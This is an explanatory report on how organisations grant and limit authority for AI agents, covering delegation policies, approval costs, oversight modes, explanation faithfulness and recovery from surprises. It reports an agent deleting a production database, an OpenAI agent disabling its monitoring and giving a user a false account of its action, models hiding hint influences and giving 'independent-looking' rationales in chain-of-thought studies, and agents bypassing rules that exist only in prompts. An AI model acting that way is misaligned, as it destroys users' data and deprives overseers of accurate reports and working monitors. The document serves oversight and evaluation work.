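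They also list conditions that rule out an agent however many criteria it meets. One is that its actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Read literally, this condition would rule out the hospital system too, but they avoid this by forbidding the agent to take the irreversible steps. The test therefore only makes sense if the team applies it to each action separately.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, describes agents as able to automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". This seems to conflict with the advice of Arora and colleagues, who would leave many of those tasks to ordinary software, and IMDA agrees that fixed workflows serve some uses better. A cautious buyer should ask both whether an agent is safe, which is the agencies' concern, and whether it is necessary, which is Arora and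 colleagues' concern. In the invoice example, ordinary software can match invoices to orders, but an agent might be worth having to deal with a supplier's rambling letter about a disputed bill.

### Writing the limits for a hospital agent

If a team can justify an agent, it writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. This covers the agent's purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, testing and later changes. The hospital's policy would include these terms:

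| Term | Hospital-discharge system |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the chart, compare medication lists, look up appointments |
| May only propose | Flag discrepancies and draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| May never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |
| Must stop | When chart data has been missing for two hours, a system is unavailable or a clinician overrides it |
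| Must hand over | When conflicts remain after a set number of attempts, or time runs out |
| May remember | The full case until it closes, then only anonymised patterns |

Stopping rules deserve as much care as permissions. Arora and colleagues treat whether an agent should keep trying as a decision the team has to make, because agents without a stopping rule often run out of control. They developed their policy with two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested it on a working system.

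Under these terms, the system has operational authority only to read, compare and look things up. Even that carries some risk, because an agent that has read a patient's record can leak it in a later step that would be harmless on its own. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs against a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any step that could send data out. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a particular step. A simpler rule, which only distinguished reading from writing, would have paused 18. The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result is little evidence about other attacks.

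### The delegation envelope

A list of permitted actions cannot settle every case, because the same action may be right on one occasion and wrong on another. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose testing each action as it comes up. The actions that pass form the "delegation envelope", within which the system may act without asking. There are four tests:

- The semantic test asks whether the action is what the person wanted.
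- The evidentiary test asks whether it rests on permitted, up-to-date information.
- The procedural test asks whether it follows an approved method.
- The institutional test asks whether the system has the authority to do it.

In their example, an employee writes, "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The agent has to identify the traveller, the trip and the new meeting time. It must use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old, and follow a set sequence of checks. Its authority covers domestic trips in the same cabin, up to a fixed fare increase. Within these limits, it places a hold on a seat and drafts a message. If the increase is close to the cap, it asks. It may not buy a ticket or change an international trip, and in those cases it must refer the matter to someone or do nothing.

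The agent will often be unsure whether an action passes. Armesto and Kolb therefore require a minimum probability, which rises with the severity of the action:

Pr(the action passes all four tests) ≥ α(R)

Here R is a severity score and α(R) is the required probability, which never falls as R rises. Suppose a company requires 95% for holding a seat and 99% for buying one. An agent that is 99% sure of each of the four tests is about 96% sure of them all if the tests are independent, so it may hold the seat but not buy it.

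The formula does not specify where the probability comes from. If the agent supplies it, an overconfident agent will give itself more authority, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently did not doubt that it was working on a test system. The edge of the envelope also needs a definition, because the threshold only separates actions that reach it from those that don't. A company could require the agent to ask whenever the fare increase is within 10% of the cap. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a company that develops such systems, offer no new experiments, so the envelope is a way to organise a grant of authority and not yet a proven safeguard.

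Some of the tests don't need a probability. Ordinary software can check whether a flight is domestic or a fare exceeds the cap, and can block the transaction regardless of the agent's judgment. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends enforcing important prohibitions independently of the agent's interpretation wherever possible. IMDA gives similar advice about approvals, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

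Limits on single actions also fail to prevent harmful combinations. A company may allow someone to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same invoice. Armesto and Kolb add a separate test for sequences of actions, which covers their order, their combined risk and the separation of duties. An invoice agent with a limit of $5,000 per payment would need a daily limit too, or it could pay out $500,000 in a hundred permitted payments.

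### When approval is worth its cost

For actions that a company could either approve one by one or leave to the system, a short calculation helps. Let p be the chance that the action is right and L the loss if it is wrong. Without review, the expected loss is (1−p)L. A reviewer who catches a share q of the errors saves q(1−p)L on average, at a cost of c per review. Approval pays when

q(1−p)L > c

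Suppose the invoice software is right 99% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, each review costs $4, and a wrong payment is a total loss. Reviewing a $5,000 payment then saves 0.6 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $30 on average, while reviewing a $200 payment saves $1.20. Review is worth its cost only for payments above about $667.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar model in which one unreviewed error can lead to others. If errors do not spread, the company should review every action when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each is too small to justify review by itself. In the model's example, where the harm is a third of the cost of review, the company should review about a fifth of actions.

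The calculation depends heavily on p. This table gives the average saving from review if q is still 60%:

| Chance the action is right | $200 payment | $5,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $6.00 | $150 |
| 99% | $1.20 | $30 |
| 99.9% | $0.12 | $3 |

At $4 a review, checking is worth the cost for both payments if the software is right 95% of the time, but for neither if it is right 99.9% of the time. A company that has watched the software for a week cannot tell which rate applies, and should keep reviewing payments before they go out until it has a better estimate.

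The value of q is also uncertain and has to come from measuring what reviewers catch. It may fall as the number of requests grows. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts approve them by reflex. Reviewing the $200 payments could therefore make the review of the $5,000 payments worse, and c does not include this effect.

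The calculation is unsuitable for catastrophic losses because it only compares acting with review to acting without it, and leaves out the option of not letting the system act. If a mistake would cost $50 million, the same figures give a saving of $300,000 per review, so review is well worth paying for. But the reviewer still misses 40% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $200,000 every time the system acts. The calculation also relies on averages. A company can absorb a few bad $200 payments among thousands of good ones, but if the third action bankrupts it, it can't make up the loss on later ones.

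If the harm is irreversible, L may have no sensible price. A refund can correct a mistaken payment, but no payment can restore a patient's life or make a leaked medical record private again. Also, the company saves the $4, but somebody else may bear the loss.

These cases need fixed rules that take priority over the calculation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a suitable order: first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Five Eyes guidance calls for human approval where errors could do serious damage, such as when an agent would reset a system or delete critical records. A company should first consider prohibiting the actions where errors would do the most damage.

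### When there is no time to ask

Some actions with severe consequences cannot wait for approval. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches four kinds of human oversight to the work of running critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set limits and fallbacks beforehand, with no routine part in operation | Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds |
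| Human on the loop | Watch the system and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crisis management and disaster recovery |

Load balancing is a difficult case because a mistake could black out a city, which argues for human approval, but a failure could spread through the grid before anyone had read the approval request. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there only if engineers build constraints and fallbacks into the design to keep the system safe. When there is no time for approval, the severity of a possible mistake thus determines how much protection engineers must build in.

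They want people in command during a crisis because AI systems struggle with events unlike their training data, though they concede that stress and information overload make human decisions worse. Their argument draws on earlier research rather than a trial of the four modes, so the table is a starting point for each function. One system may need several modes. A grid operator might let software run a network under supervision on an ordinary day but require approval for each reconnection after a storm. Whoever writes the grant then has to specify what triggers the change and who declares it. A person can also be "in command" under the other three modes, since anyone who writes a grant is setting goals and limits.

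### Who answers for the result

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the task, and that both parties need to know who is accountable for the outcome. This becomes difficult when a company's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, because the company cannot realistically inspect the third agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose making each agent answerable for all the work it delegates, and letting it hand over only the permissions that the smaller task requires.

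Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks" at set points in the delegation chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money of its own to lose, so a company has to take on that liability for it. They also suggest that whoever takes on a task put up a financial stake beforehand, and that a spending mandate cap the possible loss. Neither measure helps much with harm that money can't repair.

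A grant can also name the wrong person. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation puts someone in the chain to take the blame without giving them real control. In the invoice example, this person could be a clerk who has to approve 400 payments a day. The grant should name a manager who can lower the limits, assign more reviewers or switch the software off.

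Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks if these arrangements would take more effort than the work is worth. Someone should still be accountable for the decision to exempt them.

### Setting an expiry date

Cuneo and colleagues include a duration in their version of the written grant, along with the conditions for escalation and revocation. Their fictional example is a banking assistant that prepares payments for clients. Each approval covers one payee, account, amount, currency and date. If any of these changes, the client must approve again. Unused approvals expire. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would likewise give an agent access only when a task needs it and for as long as the task lasts.

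An expiry date for the whole grant makes someone reconsider it even if nothing has gone wrong. The date should leave enough time to collect evidence, allowing for delays like the one before Doctronic's launch in Utah.

The system may also change before the date arrives. Cuneo and colleagues require a new assessment when the model, tools, data or scale of use changes, and a new decision before the system gets more authority. Arora and colleagues' policy would require the hospital to retest the limits and escalation rules after every model upgrade and get clinical approval again. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so the grant should name the version it covers, and the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

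## Testing whether the system can justify its actions

A written grant of authority limits what a system may do, but the people who sign it also need reason to think the system will choose well within those limits. They can ask it why it acts as it does and check the answer. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) calls the ability to give such answers "explainable agency". Its example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission with little or no contact, then reports to a human supervisor and answers questions about particular decisions.

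Langley and colleagues ask four things of such an agent. It should explain how it planned, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose one over the others. It should report what it then did, at the level of detail the listener wants. If events departed from the plan, it should say how it adapted and why, what would have been better in hindsight, and what it would have done in other circumstances. And it should describe all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise.

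Suppose an agent rebooks a business trip because a meeting has moved. In a good account, the agent would explain that it found three flights, rejected the cheapest because it landed only 40 minutes before the meeting, and tried to hold a seat on the second. When the airline's system failed to respond, the agent held a seat on the third. If the agent reported only that option 3 had the highest score, its account would be true but nearly useless.

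To answer questions like these, the agent has to record, as it works, the options, the reasons for each choice, the steps it took and the anomalies that made it change course. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. They were writing about agents that plan by searching through explicit options. The reasons such an agent stores are the same data that settled its choices, so reading them out gives a true account. A language model doesn't store its reasons this way. The text it writes before acting may or may not drive the action, and if someone asks about the action later, the model writes a new explanation.

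### Before, during and after the action

A person who approves an action before it happens may have less than a minute to decide. They need to see the proposed action, the few facts it rests on, the main alternative and anything the agent could not establish. For example, if an invoice agent proposes to change a supplier's bank details, the approver most needs to know that the request came by email and that nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm the change.

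An operator watching a system has even less time, and mostly needs to know what it is about to do and whether that departs from the plan. By the time Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert, even a good explanation of its reasoning would not have helped the operator.

Investigators were not there when the system acted, but they have time to study the full record, and they need all of it, including what the system detected or read, which version of the software was running, and which options it rejected. The NTSB could establish how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian at each moment because the car had stored the data. A summary written for an approver would be a poor substitute, since whoever wrote it also decided what to leave out. Langley and colleagues focused mainly on this kind of reporting after the event, which they thought far harder than explaining single choices as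 they arise.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A plausible explanation gives reasons that would justify an action, but it is faithful only if it names the factors that produced the action. Suppose an invoice agent pays a bill that has no purchase order and writes, "The amount matches this supplier's usual monthly charge." The amount does match, and an accountant might accept the reason. But if the agent paid because the covering email said that the finance director was waiting, the explanation is unfaithful, and the company can't use it to predict what the agent will do when a thief makes the same claim in an email.

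*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) warns that in computer security such explanations come to replace evidence. For example, an agent writes that its patch fixes a vulnerability, the claim reads well, and nobody tests the patch.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

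- The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. To detect this, testers add something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write something in order to solve the problem, while the words themselves do not reflect the computation. Testers delete or alter parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
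- The wording may carry hidden information. Testers reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words were doing work that no reader could see.

A company that rents a model can run the first test on any agent, but it usually can't run the last two because they require control over the reasoning text.

### Changing one factor at a time

For an invoice agent, the test could go like this:

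1. Choose a decision and a factor that should affect it, such as whether the bank account on an invoice matches the one on file.
2. Write down what ought to happen. If the accounts differ, the agent should hold the payment and give the mismatch as its reason.
3. Run an ordinary invoice 20 times in a test copy of the system and record what the agent does.
4. Change only the account number and run it another 20 times.
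5. Compare the actions. If the agent paid 19 times with the original number and 3 times with the changed one, the account number matters. If it paid 19 times and 17 times, the difference could easily be chance.
6. Read the explanations from the second set and count how many give the mismatch as the reason.

The repetition is necessary because a language model's explanations, like its answers, can vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a single run therefore can't definitively show that an explanation is faithful, and that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. Repeated runs address only the first criticism. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model perform worse, so a company should test the agent with the same instructions it will have when deployed.

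The result for each changed invoice falls into one of four groups:

| | Explanation gives the mismatch as the reason or a concern | Explanation does not mention the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds the payment** | Right action, and faithful as far as this test can show | Right action for some other reason, which may be absent next time |
| **Agent pays** | The agent registered the problem, but this did not stop it | The agent missed the problem or left it out |

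The top right cell is the easiest to overlook, because a test that looked only at actions would count it as a success.

The company should then repeat the test with a detail that should not affect the decision, such as the word "urgent" or the finance director's name. If the agent pays more often when the director's name appears, it needs fixing, even if its explanations say that the name influenced it. If the explanations never mention the name, people could not have found the fault by reading them.

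The test can mislead when two factors are each enough to produce the action. If an invoice has the wrong account number and is also a duplicate, correcting the number will not release the payment, even though the agent may be right that the number mattered. To find out, the tester has to correct each problem separately and both together.

### Explanations that help people predict

Langley and colleagues suggested another measure: whether people who have heard an agent's explanations can predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a large experiment, with other language models doing the predicting. They asked a model, for instance, whether a patient with a certain profile had heart disease, and why. They then altered one or two details of the profile, such as the patient's age, and five other models predicted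 the new answer, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of prediction error that an explanation removes. If predictors are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with one, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of about 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than those that other models, including stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

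However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so the stated principle had not decided the first case, at least not by itself.

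For the leading models, about 7% of explanations were misleading in this way. If the rate were the same for payment decisions, a clerk who read 100 explanations a day would see about seven misleading ones, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. Mayne and colleagues tested yes-or-no judgements on short descriptions, so the rate for an agent that works for hours could be higher or lower. Their results support using explanations to learn how an agent generally behaves, but give much weaker support for relying on a single explanation to approve a serious action.

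### The hint experiments

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it on other models. Chen's team took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one covering many academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. They gave each question to a model with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, an answer key left in the question's metadata, and information from unauthorised access. When a hint changed the model's answer, the team checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

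Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, made models exploit the hints more often, yet they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Although these rates are low, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

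Both models Anthropic tested are now nearly two years old. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. An AI judge then decided whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a looser method that began with a keyword search and accepted any matching mention. The table shows rounded rates for some of the models.

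| Model | Anthropic's experiment | Young, AI judge | Young, keyword search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 75% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | – | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 68% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 85% | 95% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | – | 40% | 37% |

DeepSeek-R1's measured faithfulness rate is 39%, 75% or 95%, depending on who tested it and how. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in between. A faithfulness rate therefore reflects the test as well as the model, so a tester should decide beforehand what counts as naming a factor. For example, reasoning that includes "a professor favours B" mentions the professor without identifying the professor's view as the reason for the answer.

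The differences between hints are more useful to someone deciding what an agent may do on its own. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79% of cases, the expert's opinion in 54%, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 36%. An agent at work often meets the last two, in a manager's remark or its own notes from last week, and those are the influences its reasoning is most likely to leave out. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, although a company would also want to know about shortcuts that work.

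Using a keyword search, Young also found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but the figures don't establish that, since a model asked to choose one of four options will usually give a short answer. Even so, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

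These experiments, like any test that compares single runs, can mistake chance for influence. Young ran each question once without a hint, so if a model switched to the hinted answer by chance, Young counted it as influenced by the hint and as unfaithful for not mentioning it. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from paying invoices. The results show that such omissions are common across many models, but not how often a particular agent will make them.

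### Whether written reasoning is still reliable in 2026

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called the chance to monitor models through their written reasoning "new and fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They were right about the fragility. Davies and Bearman report that by the autumn of 2026 all three companies had disclosed problems with monitoring their most advanced models this way. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative.

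OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account. In OpenAI's tests, Astra performed a task and a second model tried to work out from Astra's reasoning what had influenced Astra. This was harder than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the evidence was missing. When Astra wrote more, the difference mostly disappeared.

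Even then, the gap remained in two groups of tasks, one involving health questions and a patient's opinion, and the other involving destructive actions. In these tasks, the testers introduced a change that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This is the same problem as in the example of the invoice agent and the finance director, and it occurred in one of the strongest models available. A faithful explanation would be most valuable for destructive actions.

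Oddly, Astra's final answers to those same health questions acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's had. Young, by contrast, found far more acknowledgement in the reasoning than in the answers. Neither the reasoning nor the answers reliably disclose the influence more often, so a tester should examine both.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI found that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only its actions. If a model writes "I'll skip the check to save time", a monitor can act on that. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the model may not have written the suspicious part down.

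Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI also expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reports that models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning as they get better at predicting text in general, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning looks like. Pachocki and colleagues call these imperfect indicators. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

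Many customers can't read the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what the companies offered in May, OpenAI supplied summaries of the reasoning and withheld the full text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models omitted both by default. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the raw text and to publish results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. None of the three companies yet publishes the full set. A buyer therefore has to test the explanations its own staff will see, and should not assume that a developer's results for raw reasoning apply to those explanations.

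### Checking explanations against independent logs

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had given a user a false account of its own action. A company should therefore never rely on an agent's report as the only record of what the agent did.

The log has to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to, such as the payment system, the hosting company or the gateway that carries the agent's commands. An auditor can then check each factual claim in an explanation against the log. If the invoice agent writes that it compared the bill with the purchase order, the log should contain a request for that order, made before the payment. If it doesn't, the claim is false, however sensible it sounds. A log of "decision points" that the agent writes itself does not help, because it is only another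 explanation.

Logs, by contrast, show that the agent opened the purchase order, but not whether the order affected its decision. An agent could open every document it should, ignore them all and pay because the email contained the word "urgent". The auditor therefore needs both the log, to establish what the agent did, and the changed-factor test, to establish what influenced it.

### Should authority depend on explanation?

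Langley and colleagues wrote that people will not trust autonomous agents that cannot explain their decisions. A stricter view is that people should not give such agents authority at all. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Nobody should grant authority without good reason to expect that the system will act acceptably in the situations it will meet.
2. Some of those situations will differ from all the tests, so past results cannot provide that reason by themselves.
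3. Knowing why the system acts as it does can provide it, because good reasons carry over to new situations.
4. Only a faithful explanation reveals why the system acts.

It follows that nobody should grant authority to a system that cannot explain itself faithfully.

The first premise is hard to reject, though how good the reason must be depends on the stakes. The Doctronic pilot supports the second premise. A program that approved every renewal would have scored well in the pilot, but it would have kept approving renewals even when a patient reported a dangerous side effect.

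The third is only partly true. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS could have given a faithful explanation that it pushed the nose down because the sensor showed a steep angle. The reasoning was sound, but the sensor reading was false. Such an explanation helps only if somebody can check the facts in time.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Engineers can read ordinary software to see why it acts, and the changed-factor test shows what drives an agent's actions even if the agent explains nothing. Explanations still help the tester choose which factors to vary first, since nobody can vary them all. So the argument gives good reason to find out why a system acts, but an explanation from the system is only one way to do that.

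Critics also object that society doesn't apply this rule elsewhere. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and patients took it because it worked, though pharmacologists did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. People also trust colleagues with tasks without inspecting their brains, and people's accounts of themselves are not very reliable either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment on people that resembles the hint experiments. Shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position.

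Dykstra responds to the comparison with people by arguing that trust in them rests on much more than their record. A colleague who approves a change can be questioned and punished for it. People work slowly enough for audits and meetings to keep up. An outsider has to deceive a person to steer them, but may be able to steer an agent just by getting text into its inputs. People often say when they are unsure, while an AI system tends to sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds.

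A company can fix the first two problems itself by naming a manager who is responsible for the agent and limiting how much the agent can do in a day. The other two are harder to fix from outside, and they are good reasons to ask more of an agent than of a clerk. But they require the agent to resist manipulation and be honest about its doubts, which it could do without being able to explain itself.

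The comparison with medicines fails because both an agent and the people who write to it can change after testing. A medicine is tested in trials with fixed doses and defined groups of patients, and its molecule stays the same afterwards. An agent's record stops applying once its supplier replaces the model. People may also deliberately change their behaviour to exploit the agent, which a disease cannot do.

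The best case for requiring explanations is that they matter most where no track record exists. If an agent has matched 10,000 invoices and people have checked the results, its explanations add little. But an agent that proposes to delete a live database has no such record, and no company would want to build one, so the approver has to rely mostly on the agent's reasons.

An agent's explanation of an unprecedented action is worth very little if nobody has tested whether its explanations are faithful, and OpenAI's results show that faithfulness on ordinary tasks may not extend to destructive ones. Even faithful explanations do not guarantee that the people who read them will make good decisions, and in one experiment with nurses explanations did not improve results. The rule "no authority without explanation" is therefore too strict for routine work and too lenient for drastic actions. A good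 record is enough to let an agent do routine, reversible work. For a drastic action with no record behind it, a person should check the facts independently and decide, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

### What to require before signing

Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand these systems, and instead asks people to state their assumptions, show their evidence, admit what they don't know and keep all of this up to date. The checks below apply the same idea to an agent's explanations. The company should set the pass mark for each check before it sees any results, and set a higher one for irreversible actions.

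| Requirement | How to check it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports its options, its reasons and any departure from its plan | Ask about a sample of past actions, including some that went wrong | It lists no rejected options, or describes the plan as if nothing had changed |
| Explanations name the factors that drive the action | Change one relevant factor and run each version many times | The action changes, but the explanation gives another reason |
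| Irrelevant pressure has no effect | Add "urgent", a senior person's name or a note of an earlier decision | The agent acts differently and never mentions the addition |
| Explanations help people predict | Have staff predict the agent's next decisions with and without them | Staff do no better with the explanations, or do worse |
| The agent admits what it does not know | Remove a document that the decision depends on | The explanation is as confident as before, or cites the missing document |
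| Factual claims match an independent log | Trace each claim in a sample of explanations to an entry | The agent claims a check that the log does not show, or can edit the log |
| Each reader gets a usable account | Time an approver, and rehearse an investigation | The approver gets three pages, and the investigator gets only a summary |
| The results apply to the current system | Repeat the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change | The test file describes a version that the supplier has since replaced |

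## Testing whether the system recovers from surprises

People can learn from a faithful explanation how a system decides while its assumptions hold. They also need to know what it does when an assumption fails, which depends partly on how well its designers anticipated such failures.

For an agent that pays invoices, a bill in an unusual layout is planned-for variation, because the designers expected layouts to differ and tested the agent on examples. A day-long failure of the bank's payment system is a recognised but unmodelled risk. People know it can happen, but nobody has worked out what the agent would do with 300 payments that have neither succeeded nor failed. A true surprise is something the designers never anticipated, such as two banks merging and giving all their customers new account numbers overnight. The agent's fraud check would work as designed and hold every payment to those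 customers, leaving dozens of honest suppliers unpaid.

Ordinary tests cover the layouts, and the company can write and rehearse a plan for the bank failure. Because it can't write one for the merger, it depends on the agent and the people around it to notice the problem, limit the harm and work out a solution.

### Brittleness and spare capacity

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, proposed a theory of this ability in 2018. A brittle system works well up to the limit of its competence and then suddenly collapses. A system with what Woods calls "graceful extensibility" can keep working beyond that limit, because it has spare capacity or can borrow some from neighbouring systems. He calls the remaining room to respond "capacity for manoeuvre", and the point where it runs out "saturation". He advises getting more capacity as saturation approaches,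 because after saturation it is too late.

A queue is a simple example of how sudden the collapse can be. Suppose ten remote operators answer requests from driverless cars, at two a minute each, so they can handle 20 a minute. When 18 requests a minute come in, a car typically waits a few seconds. If demand rises by less than 40%, to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute, even though the operators work as fast as before. After 20 minutes, a hundred cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an operator.

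The theory doesn't specify how much spare capacity is enough, which makes it less useful to a buyer. Extra operators are idle on most days, so a manager who looks at average demand will be tempted to cut them. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) cites mathematical demonstrations for flight controls and digital services, but much of the support for Woods's ideas comes from studies of past accidents.

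### The six steps of recovery

| Step | How engineers build it | How it fails | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an assumption has failed | Compare what the system expected with what happened | The checks cover the wrong things | The system carries on, or repeats a correction that isn't working |
| Limit harm | Slow down, suspend risky permissions or enter a safe state | The safe state is harmful in these circumstances | Other people are still in trouble after the system stops |
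| Diagnose | Consult an independent source without changing anything | The system accepts the first explanation that fits | It tries the same fix again and again |
| Replan or ask for help | Prepare alternatives and staff a help line | The new plan rests on the same false assumption, or everyone asks at once | A workaround nobody expected, or a growing queue |
| Resume | Check the current state, then restart gradually | The system acts on an outdated picture | Duplicate or missing actions |
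| Report | Send an account to people, with logs the system can't edit | The system reports success or leaves out the problem | People hear about it from customers |

Suppose the invoice agent sends a $5,000 payment and the bank's system doesn't reply. A badly built agent assumes the payment failed and sends the money again, perhaps paying twice. A better one notices that the confirmation is late and stops sending payments through that bank. It then checks the bank's list of recent transactions to see whether the first payment went through. If the list is unavailable, it asks a person. Before it resumes payments, it checks whether anyone has paid the invoice by hand, and afterwards it reports which payments were in doubt.

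A system should limit harm before it diagnoses the problem, because a diagnosis takes time and may be wrong. Uber's test car instead delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard. The Cruise car resumed driving before anyone had diagnosed the collision.

Measures to limit harm can also make recovery harder. Woods summarises a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that an automated system that compensates for another's fault can put the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. False alerts can prompt crews to do the wrong thing. A test of recovery therefore has to include cases where the safeguard is faulty.

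### Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect

Noticing a surprise is the hardest step to build, because the system has to detect that the world no longer matches its model. One approach is to compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. Another, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers, such as "fox squirrel or grey squirrel", with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer in, say, 99% of cases. A large set indicates uncertainty.

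The 99% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones that engineers used to calibrate the method, so it can fail when something surprising happens. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise notes that most machine learning algorithms assume that the data keep following the same pattern, and break down when the pattern changes. Examples of novelty are also difficult to collect, because designers struggle to anticipate how it will enter the environment.

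False alarms are another problem. Suppose a system meets 10,000 situations a day, one of which is truly new. A detector that catches 95% of new situations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones will raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most one correct alarm, so staff will soon ignore it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, gives a real example in *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019). Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events to look for people with outstanding warrants. The system found 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms.

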